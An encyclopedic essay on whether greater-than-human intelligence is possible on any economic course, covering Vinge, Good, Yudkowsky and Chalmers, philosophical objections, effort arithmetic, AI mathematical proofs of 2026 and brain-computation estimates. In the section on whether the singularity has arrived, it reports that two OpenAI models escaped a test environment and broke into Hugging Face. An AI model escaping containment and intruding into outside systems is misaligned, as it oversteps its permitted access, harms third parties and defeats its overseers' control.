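# Is a technological singularity possible at all? Whether any economic course could rule out transhuman intelligence

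## What is being claimed, and the argument for it

The technological singularity is the use of technology to create greater-than-human intelligence. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the term this meaning in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Other writers have since used it for faster progress, self-improving machines and the limit of what anyone can predict. Most of the debate concerns when it might happen and how it would affect people, but a more basic question is whether it can happen at all, and whether the economy could prevent it. Building a new kind of mind takes money, equipment and skilled people, and a crash, a long slump or a shrinking population could cut the supply of all three.

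One answer is that no plausible economic course makes intelligence beyond the human level impossible. An economic course here is a path of investment, demand, population and growth that the world economy could follow. Defenders of this thesis hold that the necessary technology exists or is near, that crashes and slumps interrupt the work without ending it, and that bottlenecks and hardware limits only delay it. The wording is not any particular writer's, but the parts of the argument come mostly from Vinge and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and some are stronger than others.

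### Where the idea comes from

In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased a conversation with John von Neumann about the "ever-accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge quotes the passage but departs from it, because von Neumann appeared to mean ordinary progress, which can accelerate without any mind more capable than a human one.

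In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one than people can, and its successor could in turn design a better one still. He called this feedback an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more likely than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

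Vinge used von Neumann's word "singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His essay presents the intelligence explosion as a consequence, because once such an intelligence drives progress, that progress should include making still abler ones at shorter and shorter intervals. The singularity could happen without an explosion if the next improvement proved too hard for a machine somewhat abler than any human. Vinge blurred this distinction. He first called superhumanity the essence of the singularity, but later in the same essay said the essence was the "intellectual runaway". The first reading fits his argument better, since he names the event before he asks about its consequences.

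Two other senses of "singularity" cause confusion. One is a point where old models fail. Vinge also described the singularity this way, and reported that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". But how far ahead people can see depends on the people as well as the event. A great war could make the future hard to predict without any new kind of mind, and some effects of a new kind of mind might be easy to foresee. The other sense is infinite growth in finite time. Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ* describes an AI that designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, designs the next in half the time, and continues until technology progresses infinitely fast. Showing that no real processor can keep this up would not rule out a singularity in Vinge's sense of transhuman intelligence.

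In *Sites* (1996), Yudkowsky announced an essay that urged readers to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected a discussion of Vinge's idea, with contributions from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More among others, and Yudkowsky replied in *Singularity Analysis* (1998). In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he proposed to build, by 2010 or preferably 2005, a "seed AI", a program that starts out less able than a human and redesigns itself until it is more able than one.

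Yudkowsky soon marked much of that plan as obsolete. He later wrote on his website that the word "singularity" had "acquired all sorts of unsavory connotations" and told readers to forget it. He still expected technology to break the upper bound on intelligence that has held since humans became the smartest minds around. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he returned to Good's argument and identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. That issue matters for an intelligence explosion, but the first step beyond the human level could come from human work alone.

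### What would count as transhuman intelligence

A transhuman intelligence is a mind, either artificial or an enhanced human one, that clearly exceeds the most capable humans across most intellectual work. The thesis does not depend on superintelligence, which is an intelligence far beyond the most capable humans.

A mind could qualify as transhuman by thinking faster than a human. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. At that speed, a human-equivalent mind would do a year's thinking in about half a minute and a forty-year career's worth in about twenty minutes. Vinge illustrated the limit of speed by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run very fast, would add up to any human insight. In the symposium version of the essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) added that a dog's mind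 "cleverly rewired" and then run at high speed might be different.

The rewiring is what he meant by "strong superhumanity", a difference in quality that he found hard to describe. Yudkowsky gave one concrete element of it in *Singularity Fun Theory*. Smarter minds generalise better, so they can apply what they learned from one problem to a harder, related one, and people tire of puzzles that would occupy an ape for years.

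Transhuman intelligence could also come from many minds working together. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across intellectual work generally) may arrive through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. Vinge listed a similar possibility, a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users. Numbers alone probably wouldn't make a group transhuman, since a university already outperforms its best professor and nobody calls it transhuman. A society of agents would have to work as a unit and outdo well-organised people, which is harder than outdoing one person.

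### Possible in what sense

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is technologically possible if people can build it with means they have or can develop. It is economically possible on a given course if someone on that course can command the resources to build it. Each condition is stricter than the last, so a defender of the thesis has to establish all four, and a critic can dispute any of them.

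An economic course blocks transhuman intelligence if such intelligence can never arise under that course, and delays it if it arises later than it otherwise would. The thesis does not cover extinction, because an economy with no people in it does not follow any course.

Writers on the singularity easily move between three different claims: that it is possible, that it will happen, and that it will happen soon. The third has the worst record. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good expected, and Yudkowsky's target dates have passed too. These failures do not show that a singularity is impossible, but they are some evidence that creating one takes more work than its advocates supposed. Worley reported that Singularitarians, who work to bring the singularity about, regard it as inevitable. Vinge went almost as far, writing that "if the technological Singularity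 can happen, it will".

The thesis is that transhuman intelligence remains achievable on every plausible economic course. This is weaker than claiming that every course leads to it, which also assumes that somebody will always choose to develop it. People don't always do what they have the means to do. For example, the world could afford to put people on the Moon throughout the half century after 1972, but nobody did.

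### The four premises

The case for the thesis rests on four premises.

1. Minds beyond the human level are physically possible.
2. At least one route to them needs only technology that exists or is near.
3. On every plausible economic course, the resources for the work keep coming, or return after an interruption.
4. Bottlenecks and hardware limits delay the work but do not block it.

Good assumed that transhuman intelligence is physically possible. Vinge offered a little support for this, reporting that participants at a workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines in August 1992 generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates. He conceded that this agreement was unsurprising at a workshop titled "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks". He also named the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as respected opponents and allowed that, if they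 were right, the singularity might never come.

Vinge supported the premise about routes by listing four: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, networks that do so together with their users, interfaces that join people closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He counted this variety as a further reason for confidence, but it is a weaker reason than it looks, because by his own account the first three routes all depend on better computer hardware. Such hardware is a prerequisite, a technology without which a route cannot work, and routes that share a prerequisite can all fail if it is missing. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, gave a more recent version of the premise in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", meaning the scientific insights that produced the language models of the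 time. OpenAI sells such models, so his claim needs independent evidence.

The argument for continued resources is mostly about competition. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so whoever gives it up ensures that someone else gets it first. Yudkowsky adopted a maxim he called Clemmensen's Law, which holds that "the existing system suffices to permit technological advance to the singularity". By the same maxim, moderate changes to the system would hardly matter, and radical ones would probably slow progress through upheaval. He argued that a nuclear war would set humanity back ten or fifty years, but that as long as intelligence survived in the Solar System, "someone will code an AI". These arguments explain why people with the means would use them, but neither writer offered much on whether people would still have the means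 during a long decline.

Max More expected human-level AI to arrive at some point but doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent thinkers. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a self-improving AI that stalled at the human level might remain stuck through two or three doublings of computing power, but would "break through eventually", within ten years at most. His reply assumes that computing power keeps doubling. He also allowed that intelligence might have sharp and absolute limits, but thought this unlikely.

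Vinge described what would happen if hardware limits prevented a singularity. Performance curves would level off because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. The world would have very powerful machines but no way to improve them further, and it would probably feel like a golden age. He compared this to the future predicted by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, in which progress ends amid plenty. Stent himself named transhuman intelligence as a development that would prove his prediction wrong.

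### The threshold test

A simple piece of accounting connects the premises. Let R be the total effort that the first transhuman intelligence requires on some route, and let S(t) be the total effort that an economic course has supplied to that route by time t. The mind comes within reach at the first moment when

S(t) ≥ R.

An economic course delays transhuman intelligence if it makes S reach R later, and blocks it only if S never reaches R by any route, however long people wait.

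Suppose, for illustration, that R equals thirty years of work at today's rate. If a crash cuts effort by 80 percent for ten years and effort then recovers fully, those ten years produce only two years' worth of work, and the work is finished in thirty-eight years instead of thirty. If effort falls to a tenth of today's level and stays there, the work is still finished, but it takes three hundred years.

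A decline that never ends, however, can prevent a project from ever being finished. If effort shrinks by 2 percent every year for ever, the total is 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + …, which adds up to 50 years' worth of today's effort. A project that requires 30 years' worth still gets done, after about 45 years, but one that requires 60 never does. Resources that "keep coming" are therefore not enough for the thesis, because they can come in ever smaller amounts that add up to a finite total. Forgetting can also limit the total. If effort holds steady but 1 percent of the accumulated work decays each year, as skills die out and records perish, S levels off at 100 years' worth.

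R can also change. It falls when someone finds a better method, when computing gets cheaper, or when researchers in another field solve part of the problem for their own purposes. Programs well short of human ability can also lower it by doing some of the work of building their successors. In the note he added to his plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might let people build one with fewer resources than he had thought. R rises when people lose a prerequisite and have to rebuild it, or when a law adds steps to the work. If the laws of nature rule out every route to transhuman intelligence, R is infinite and economics is irrelevant.

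The real R is also distinct from anyone's estimate of it. At the 1992 workshop, a minority thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Vinge mentioned another minority who suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. These two estimates of the same gap differ by a factor of ten million.

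The test simplifies by treating effort as something people can save up a little each year. A factory or a very large computation may need a great deal at one time, so a poor world could work for a thousand years without ever being able to build or run it. Where a step has a minimum size, an economic course must supply enough at once as well as enough in total. Yudkowsky's plan contains both ideas. He thought that an institute with a couple of dozen people could "probably" reach the singularity given unlimited time, but that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring it about.

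### Whether it has already happened

If transhuman intelligence already existed, that alone would prove it possible. In July 2026 some prominent people said that the singularity had arrived. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman told a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about recent advances that included the break-in, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (Coleman, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken in May of the "foothills of the singularity", while Jensen Huang, head of the chip company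 Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up".

The reports defined the singularity that had supposedly arrived in different ways. ABC News described it as the point where AI can improve itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as AI that surpasses humans. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defined it as the threshold beyond which people cannot predict the technology's advance.

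The critics added further conditions. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter required machines both to exceed human intelligence and to improve themselves repeatedly. They credited this definition to Vinge, whose remark about the runaway gives it some support. They argued that present models fail the second condition because a model's internal parameters are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. Andreas Dengel of the German research centre DFKI likewise required acceleration, in addition to machines matching or exceeding human intelligence. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself.

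Most of this is irrelevant to a singularity in Vinge's main sense, because a mind with fixed parameters and goals set by others could still outthink everyone. An escape doesn't prove much about intelligence either. The Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that the test environment lacked proper isolation. Breadth of ability matters more, and two of the critics objected on that ground. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said that the systems were very good at coding or mathematical proofs but much weaker at common sense and at acting in the real world. The psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten tasks on which AI would have to equal the best human experts to count as generally intelligent, including writing film scripts of Oscar quality and making scientific discoveries of Nobel quality. Those judgements date from the summer, and the number of tasks that AI can't do may fall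 quickly.

Altman's wording has changed over time. His 2025 essay opened by saying that humanity was already "past the event horizon". By July 2026 he was saying that people were in the singularity. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that on December 6 he said they were "on the eve" of it. Sanders notes that the term has no agreed measurable threshold, which makes such reversals easy. Altman's latest statement puts the singularity in the future, so it cannot serve as proof that one is possible.

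Crowcroft's remark that human-level AI is "a long, long way off" does not count against the thesis either, because it only disputes the date. Riemer and Peter made a deeper objection. They argued that human and machine intelligence do not lie on a single scale, so the question of which is greater "does not compute". The definition of transhuman intelligence avoids part of this difficulty, because it compares performance across many kinds of work and does not assume a common scale. But it does assume that people can make the comparison, and that some possible mind would clearly outperform humans. If either assumption is wrong, the first premise fails regardless of how much is invested.

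## Can any intelligence exceed the human kind?

The human brain is a physical object, and evolution built it under constraints that a machine need not share. It runs on roughly 20 watts, already about a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest. The mother's pelvis or, on a rival account, her energy supply limits its size at birth. Its fastest fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, more than a million times slower than light travels through optical fibre. Physics also limits computers, but much less tightly.

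More room, power and speed would not necessarily produce a better mind. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human one, but elephants are less intelligent than humans. Evolutionary history gives a better argument that intelligence can exceed the human kind. Brains in the human line grew more capable over millions of years, and civilisation appeared soon afterwards, on that timescale. Humans are therefore probably close to the least intelligent creatures that can build a civilisation, and it would be a coincidence if that minimum were also the maximum that nature allows. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity: A Reply* that even the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, agreed that this would be surprising.

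A machine that only matched a human brain could still run faster than one, or in many copies. Chalmers imagined a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and placed it at least as far above people as people are above dogs. Each of those hundreds of minds would have to run about 160 million times faster than a brain. The example also overstates what thought alone can achieve, since the project spent much of its time building and running factories. But a transhuman intelligence could be far slower than this. A few hundred copies of an excellent scientist, working as a unit at a thousand times human speed, would probably count as one even if no single copy ever had an idea that a human couldn't have.

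### From human level to far beyond it

The earlier paper, Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, turns Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, AI far more intelligent will follow, again within decades. "Far" means at least as far above the ablest human as that human is above a mouse.

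Each premise has an exception for what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to go ahead. Whether transhuman intelligence is possible depends only on the first two premises, read as claims about what people could do.

Chalmers's main support for the first premise is brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that laws govern its parts and how they interact. People will be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves, and a simulation that behaves like an intelligent person is a human-level AI. In a criticism of an early talk, which appears on the website of the technology think tank IEET, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci took the argument to start from the growth of computing power. The published argument doesn't depend on that trend, and Chalmers thought software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware.

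Chalmers also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may evolve only through extraordinary luck. Only intelligent beings can ask the question, so they would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however rare such planets are. Octopuses provide some evidence against extreme luck, because they evolved considerable intelligence separately from humans. Chalmers accepted that the doubts were serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

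The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, and emulation isn't on its own, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Emulation is the best support for the first premise, but it therefore does little to support the second. To fill this gap, Chalmers suggested that emulated researchers, running fast or in large numbers, would help to find an extendible method.

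The third premise relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He names three structural obstacles to it. Humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence. More intelligent minds may be possible, but humans may be unable to design them. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10 percent improvement leads to a 5 percent improvement, then 2.5 percent, and so on.

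Diminishing returns would prevent an intelligence explosion without preventing transhuman intelligence. If the first machine exceeds its makers by 10 percent and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence levels off at

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21

times the makers' level. That is far short of the gap between a human and a mouse, but it is still above the makers. Only the other two obstacles could block the first step beyond humans. Chalmers thought it unlikely that evolution had recently hit an upper bound. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he said that the hundred billion or so humans who have lived fill "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. A large space makes better minds likely, but it doesn't show that people can find one.

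To show that small differences in ability can have large effects, Chalmers compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. According to a *Summary* of his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that one observation about Turing is little evidence of whether growth would continue over many generations of machines. The objection is fair, but it concerns the third premise, as does a parody that a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences proposed. Since people teach teaching, a "superteacher" could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, probably because pupils' brains have a fixed capacity. Chalmers allowed that the comparison is worth thinking about, though machine designers, unlike teachers, can replace the brain.

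The philosopher Jesse Prinz replied to Chalmers by arguing that if singularities are likely, superintelligent beings have probably already run many simulated worlds, and the people in our world are probably simulated. Their creators, he said, would destroy them before they became a threat. Chalmers answered that most simulations would probably run unobserved, like the ones scientists leave running overnight, so the creators would have little to fear from them. Prinz's scenario assumes that minds far beyond the human level can exist, so it is not an objection to the premise that they are possible.

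### Whether a machine can match a mind

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. If such a system S is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, S cannot prove some true sentence G. In effect, G means "S does not prove G". The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that no machine can equal a mind, because any theorem-proving machine corresponds to some system S, and a person can see that the system's G is true although the machine cannot prove it. Roger Penrose developed the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He held that mathematical understanding uses a process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for that process in quantum effects inside brain cells.

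The weak step is the claim that a person can see that G is true. A person can prove only that G is true if S is consistent, and S can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that S is consistent, and nobody could check that for a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave this answer in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument. Chalmers added that even if Penrose is right about the brain, engineers could build a device that uses the same quantum processes. In that case, a digital computer could not match a mind, but another kind of artificial system still might.

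Selmer Bringsjord based a version of the argument on the theory of computation. He put ordinary computers in one class and more powerful, non-computational systems in a higher one, and argued that nothing in the lower class can create anything in the higher one. Chalmers replied that a system's class is a poor measure of its intelligence. If humans are in the lower class, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and minds above Einstein's could be too. If humans are in the higher class, nature contains non-computational processes that an engineer could use.

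Two philosophical objections are harder to test. A dualist may hold that something nonphysical helps control behaviour and that nobody can copy it. Chalmers saw little evidence for this but did not regard the matter as settled. John Searle objected that a machine could behave like a person without understanding anything. His objection doesn't affect the thesis, which defines transhuman intelligence by performance.

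Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), based their objection on complexity. They argued that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system that draws energy from its surroundings, changes its own parts and depends on its whole history. The system and its situation keep changing, so samples of its past behaviour don't represent its future behaviour. For this reason, they held, no mathematical model that runs on a computer can capture the system well enough to reproduce what it does. They concluded that machines would not master human language or social life.

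Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can predict a particular brain far into the future. But an emulation only has to behave as some intelligent person might, in the way that a weather model can produce a realistic storm that never happens. A machine might also reach intelligence without modelling the brain at all, since evolution produced intelligence without a model. Language models already hold open-ended conversations, which counts against Landgrebe and Smith's argument, though they can reply that conversation falls short of mastery. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky also argued that the brain may be too complex to emulate. Chalmers answered that it might take a century to simulate cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure, and a third for the body and its environment. He admitted that these guesses "are not science", but they show how an objection from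 complexity can become an argument about when emulation will be possible.

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (Iris van Rooij and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can in practice create human-like intelligence by learning from data. Its theorem concerns an engineer with excellent methods and as many samples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She must find, in a feasible amount of time, a program whose behaviour matches human behaviour somewhat better than chance. The paper proves that any method that always succeeded at this would also solve problems that computer scientists believe no feasible method can solve.

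Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), objected to an assumption the proof makes about the data. The proof covers samples with almost any pattern, including patterns contrived to be unlearnable, whereas human behaviour has a particular structure that a learning method could exploit. Repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like" and an account of the patterns that each method finds easy to learn. In a well-known precedent, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a three-unit neural network is intractable in the worst case, yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of connections. Even a repaired theorem would apply to only one route, learning to imitate people from samples of what they do. In the terms of the threshold test, it would make the effort required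 on that route impossibly large without changing the effort required on the others.

### Whether anything can surpass one

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that people can build artificial minds but denies that any mind could be of a higher kind than the human mind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers", meaning that a person could in principle understand anything that can be explained. He models this idea on the universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run. In his view, minds differ in speed and memory, and people can use machines to increase both.

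If Deutsch is right, Vinge's "strong superhumanity", a difference in the quality of thought, doesn't exist. But Deutsch's view still allows transhuman intelligence as defined here, because speed and memory affect performance. Universality concerns what a mind could do with unlimited time, and scientists have limited time. A clerk with enough pencils and paper could carry out any computation that a supercomputer can, but most would take longer than the clerk's lifetime.

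Other critics say there is no general scale of intelligence. The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued in a 2011 blog post that specialised programs beat general learning methods by wide margins, so progress comes one field at a time. François Chollet, in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats another when results are averaged over every possible problem. He concluded that intelligence is always specialised, that human intelligence is specialised for human life, and that most of it resides in civilisation rather than in any one brain. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" meaningless.

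Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but transhuman intelligence as defined here doesn't depend on a single scale. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all conceivable problems, nearly all of which have no pattern, whereas real problems share a great deal of structure. Chollet himself later proposed a general measure of intelligence, based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and a test for comparing people with machines.

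Chalmers also restated his argument without the word "intelligence". This version needs one ability, such as programming, that helps in building systems with more of that ability, and a second, such as scientific reasoning, that people care about and that rises with the first. He acknowledged that how closely such abilities go together is an open question. Dennett complained that any measure people devise will be centred on humans, and Chalmers replied that it would then at least capture something humans care about. Szabo's point about specialisation holds up best. The first machines to outdo people may do so very unevenly, and a machine that is far ahead in ten fields but behind in forty is not a transhuman intelligence.

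A different objection is that many tasks have a ceiling. Nobody, however intelligent, can beat a player who makes no mistakes at noughts and crosses, because correct play always secures a draw. In other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because much of the error cannot be eliminated.

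A little arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability q. A common way to score forecasts is the squared error, where lower is better, and its expected value is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. If p is 0.7 and a good human forecaster says 0.6, the human's expected score is 0.22, within 5 percent of the 0.21 that a perfect forecaster would get.

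But the value of p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that further evidence would divide these events into two equal groups, one with a probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.45. The average is still 0.7, but the best possible score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. A mind that can find and use more evidence therefore has a lower limit. The ceiling argument is strongest where people already have nearly all the evidence, and it has no force in fields such as mathematics, where chance plays no part and some problems have gone unsolved for a century. It would count against transhuman intelligence in general only if most intellectual work were like forecasting elections.

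### What AI proved in autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that there was no conventional paper and that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

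Volunteers checked the proof within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves exactly the standard statement and that several independent programs accept the proof. Two of those programs come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. Andrew Sutherland confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compile without errors and depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

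In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. He set the direction, which was to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and found the corresponding real setting. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The argument needed a chain of operations called theta lifts, which stand in for a tool that doesn't exist for whole numbers. Claude proposed a chain whose length grows with the square root of the size of the problem, and Alpöge thought this would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". His 41-day timeline starts with a result that OpenAI had announced in October, so the proof drew on several people and more than one company's machines.

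Experts were surprised. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In March Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a draft proof of more than 900 pages, without AI and by a different method, though he says it still has problems. If he can repair it, the hypothesis was within reach of an unaided person, and the machine's advantage was mostly speed.

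On December 4 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces match loosely if a continuous map with a continuous inverse connects them, and strictly if there is such a map that is also smooth and has a smooth inverse. The conjecture held that any space that loosely matches the four-dimensional sphere also matches it strictly, but the model found one that matches only loosely. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one such space, while the six accompanying papers argue for infinitely many.

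The human contribution was an earlier tool called "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had developed for studying four-dimensional spaces. The lead paper uses it to detect the difference. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted to see the programme succeed and invited readers to use their own AIs to check the lead paper's version, because the Lean proof takes a different route.

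In October, OpenAI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The second half of the prize problem, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

In computer science, the 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious good method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and many researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponent. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that a method can. This matters because results about the difficulty of other problems had relied on the old assumption.

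In September OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). If all the agents ran throughout, they did about a hundred years of continuous work in under four days. No human team can compress its effort like that, so the argument from speed and copies no longer depends on imagined brain emulations.

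### Which objections the proofs weaken

These results weaken Penrose's position most. If mathematical understanding needed a process that no computer can simulate, digital computers should have done badly at finding deep proofs, yet Alpöge credits Claude with the kind of step that mathematicians call insight. The results don't affect Lucas's formal argument, because every theorem that Lean accepts is provable in a formal system, and he never denied that a machine could prove such theorems. His argument already failed because of the gap about consistency.

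The proofs do little to weaken the arguments from complexity and intractability. Mathematics has fixed rules, unlike the changing systems that Landgrebe and Smith had in mind, and a program can find proofs without behaving like a human in other respects. But the proofs also make the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues seem less relevant to the thesis, because they suggest that a machine can exceed people at demanding work without first learning to imitate them in general.

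The length of the Riemann proof bears on Deutsch's view. A mathematician who read ten pages a day would need about 68 years to finish it. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, perhaps immediately. If they do, people will understand it, as Deutsch would predict, but it will still have come from a process that ran much faster than they could follow.

Critics of a general scale can point out that the successes are narrow. Williams raised the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still "struggle to plan a wedding". Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to generalise to anything that people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. Even if he is right, a lot of intellectual work has no definite test. The results therefore show that the human level is no barrier in one of the most demanding fields, but leave open whether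 one system can exceed that level in most fields.

They also don't refute the ceiling argument, which never applied to mathematics. But the forecasts about them show how easily people can mistake missing information for chance. Just before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus still put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035, according to Mowshowitz, although by Alpöge's timeline the proof had been complete four days earlier.

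## Computing hardware: how much is needed, how much exists and where it stops

The AI models behind the proofs of autumn 2026 run in large data centres, and a mind that outdid people in most fields might need even more computing power. If it needed more than anyone could ever build, hardware would rule out transhuman intelligence on every economic course. Estimates of how much it would need usually start from the human brain, the only known system with human-level intelligence in everything.

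The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second measures a computer's speed, while total FLOP measures the size of a calculation, such as training an AI model.

### How much computing the brain does

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send brief electrical pulses to one another across junctions called synapses. The most common estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which pulses arrive and by the arithmetic it takes to model each arrival. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. On average, a synapse receives somewhere between one pulse every ten seconds and one pulse a second. The simplest models represent the effect of a pulse with a single number, the strength of the synapse, and need about 1 FLOP per pulse. Models that also track how the synapse changes may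 need 100. The low figures give

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second,

and the high ones give

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and found this range plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent.

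Nick Bostrom used the same method in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 pulses a second and 5 bits of information per pulse, which gave him about 10¹⁷ operations per second. His pulse rate was too high, because a brain whose neurons all fired 100 times a second would use far more than the 20 watts a real brain uses.

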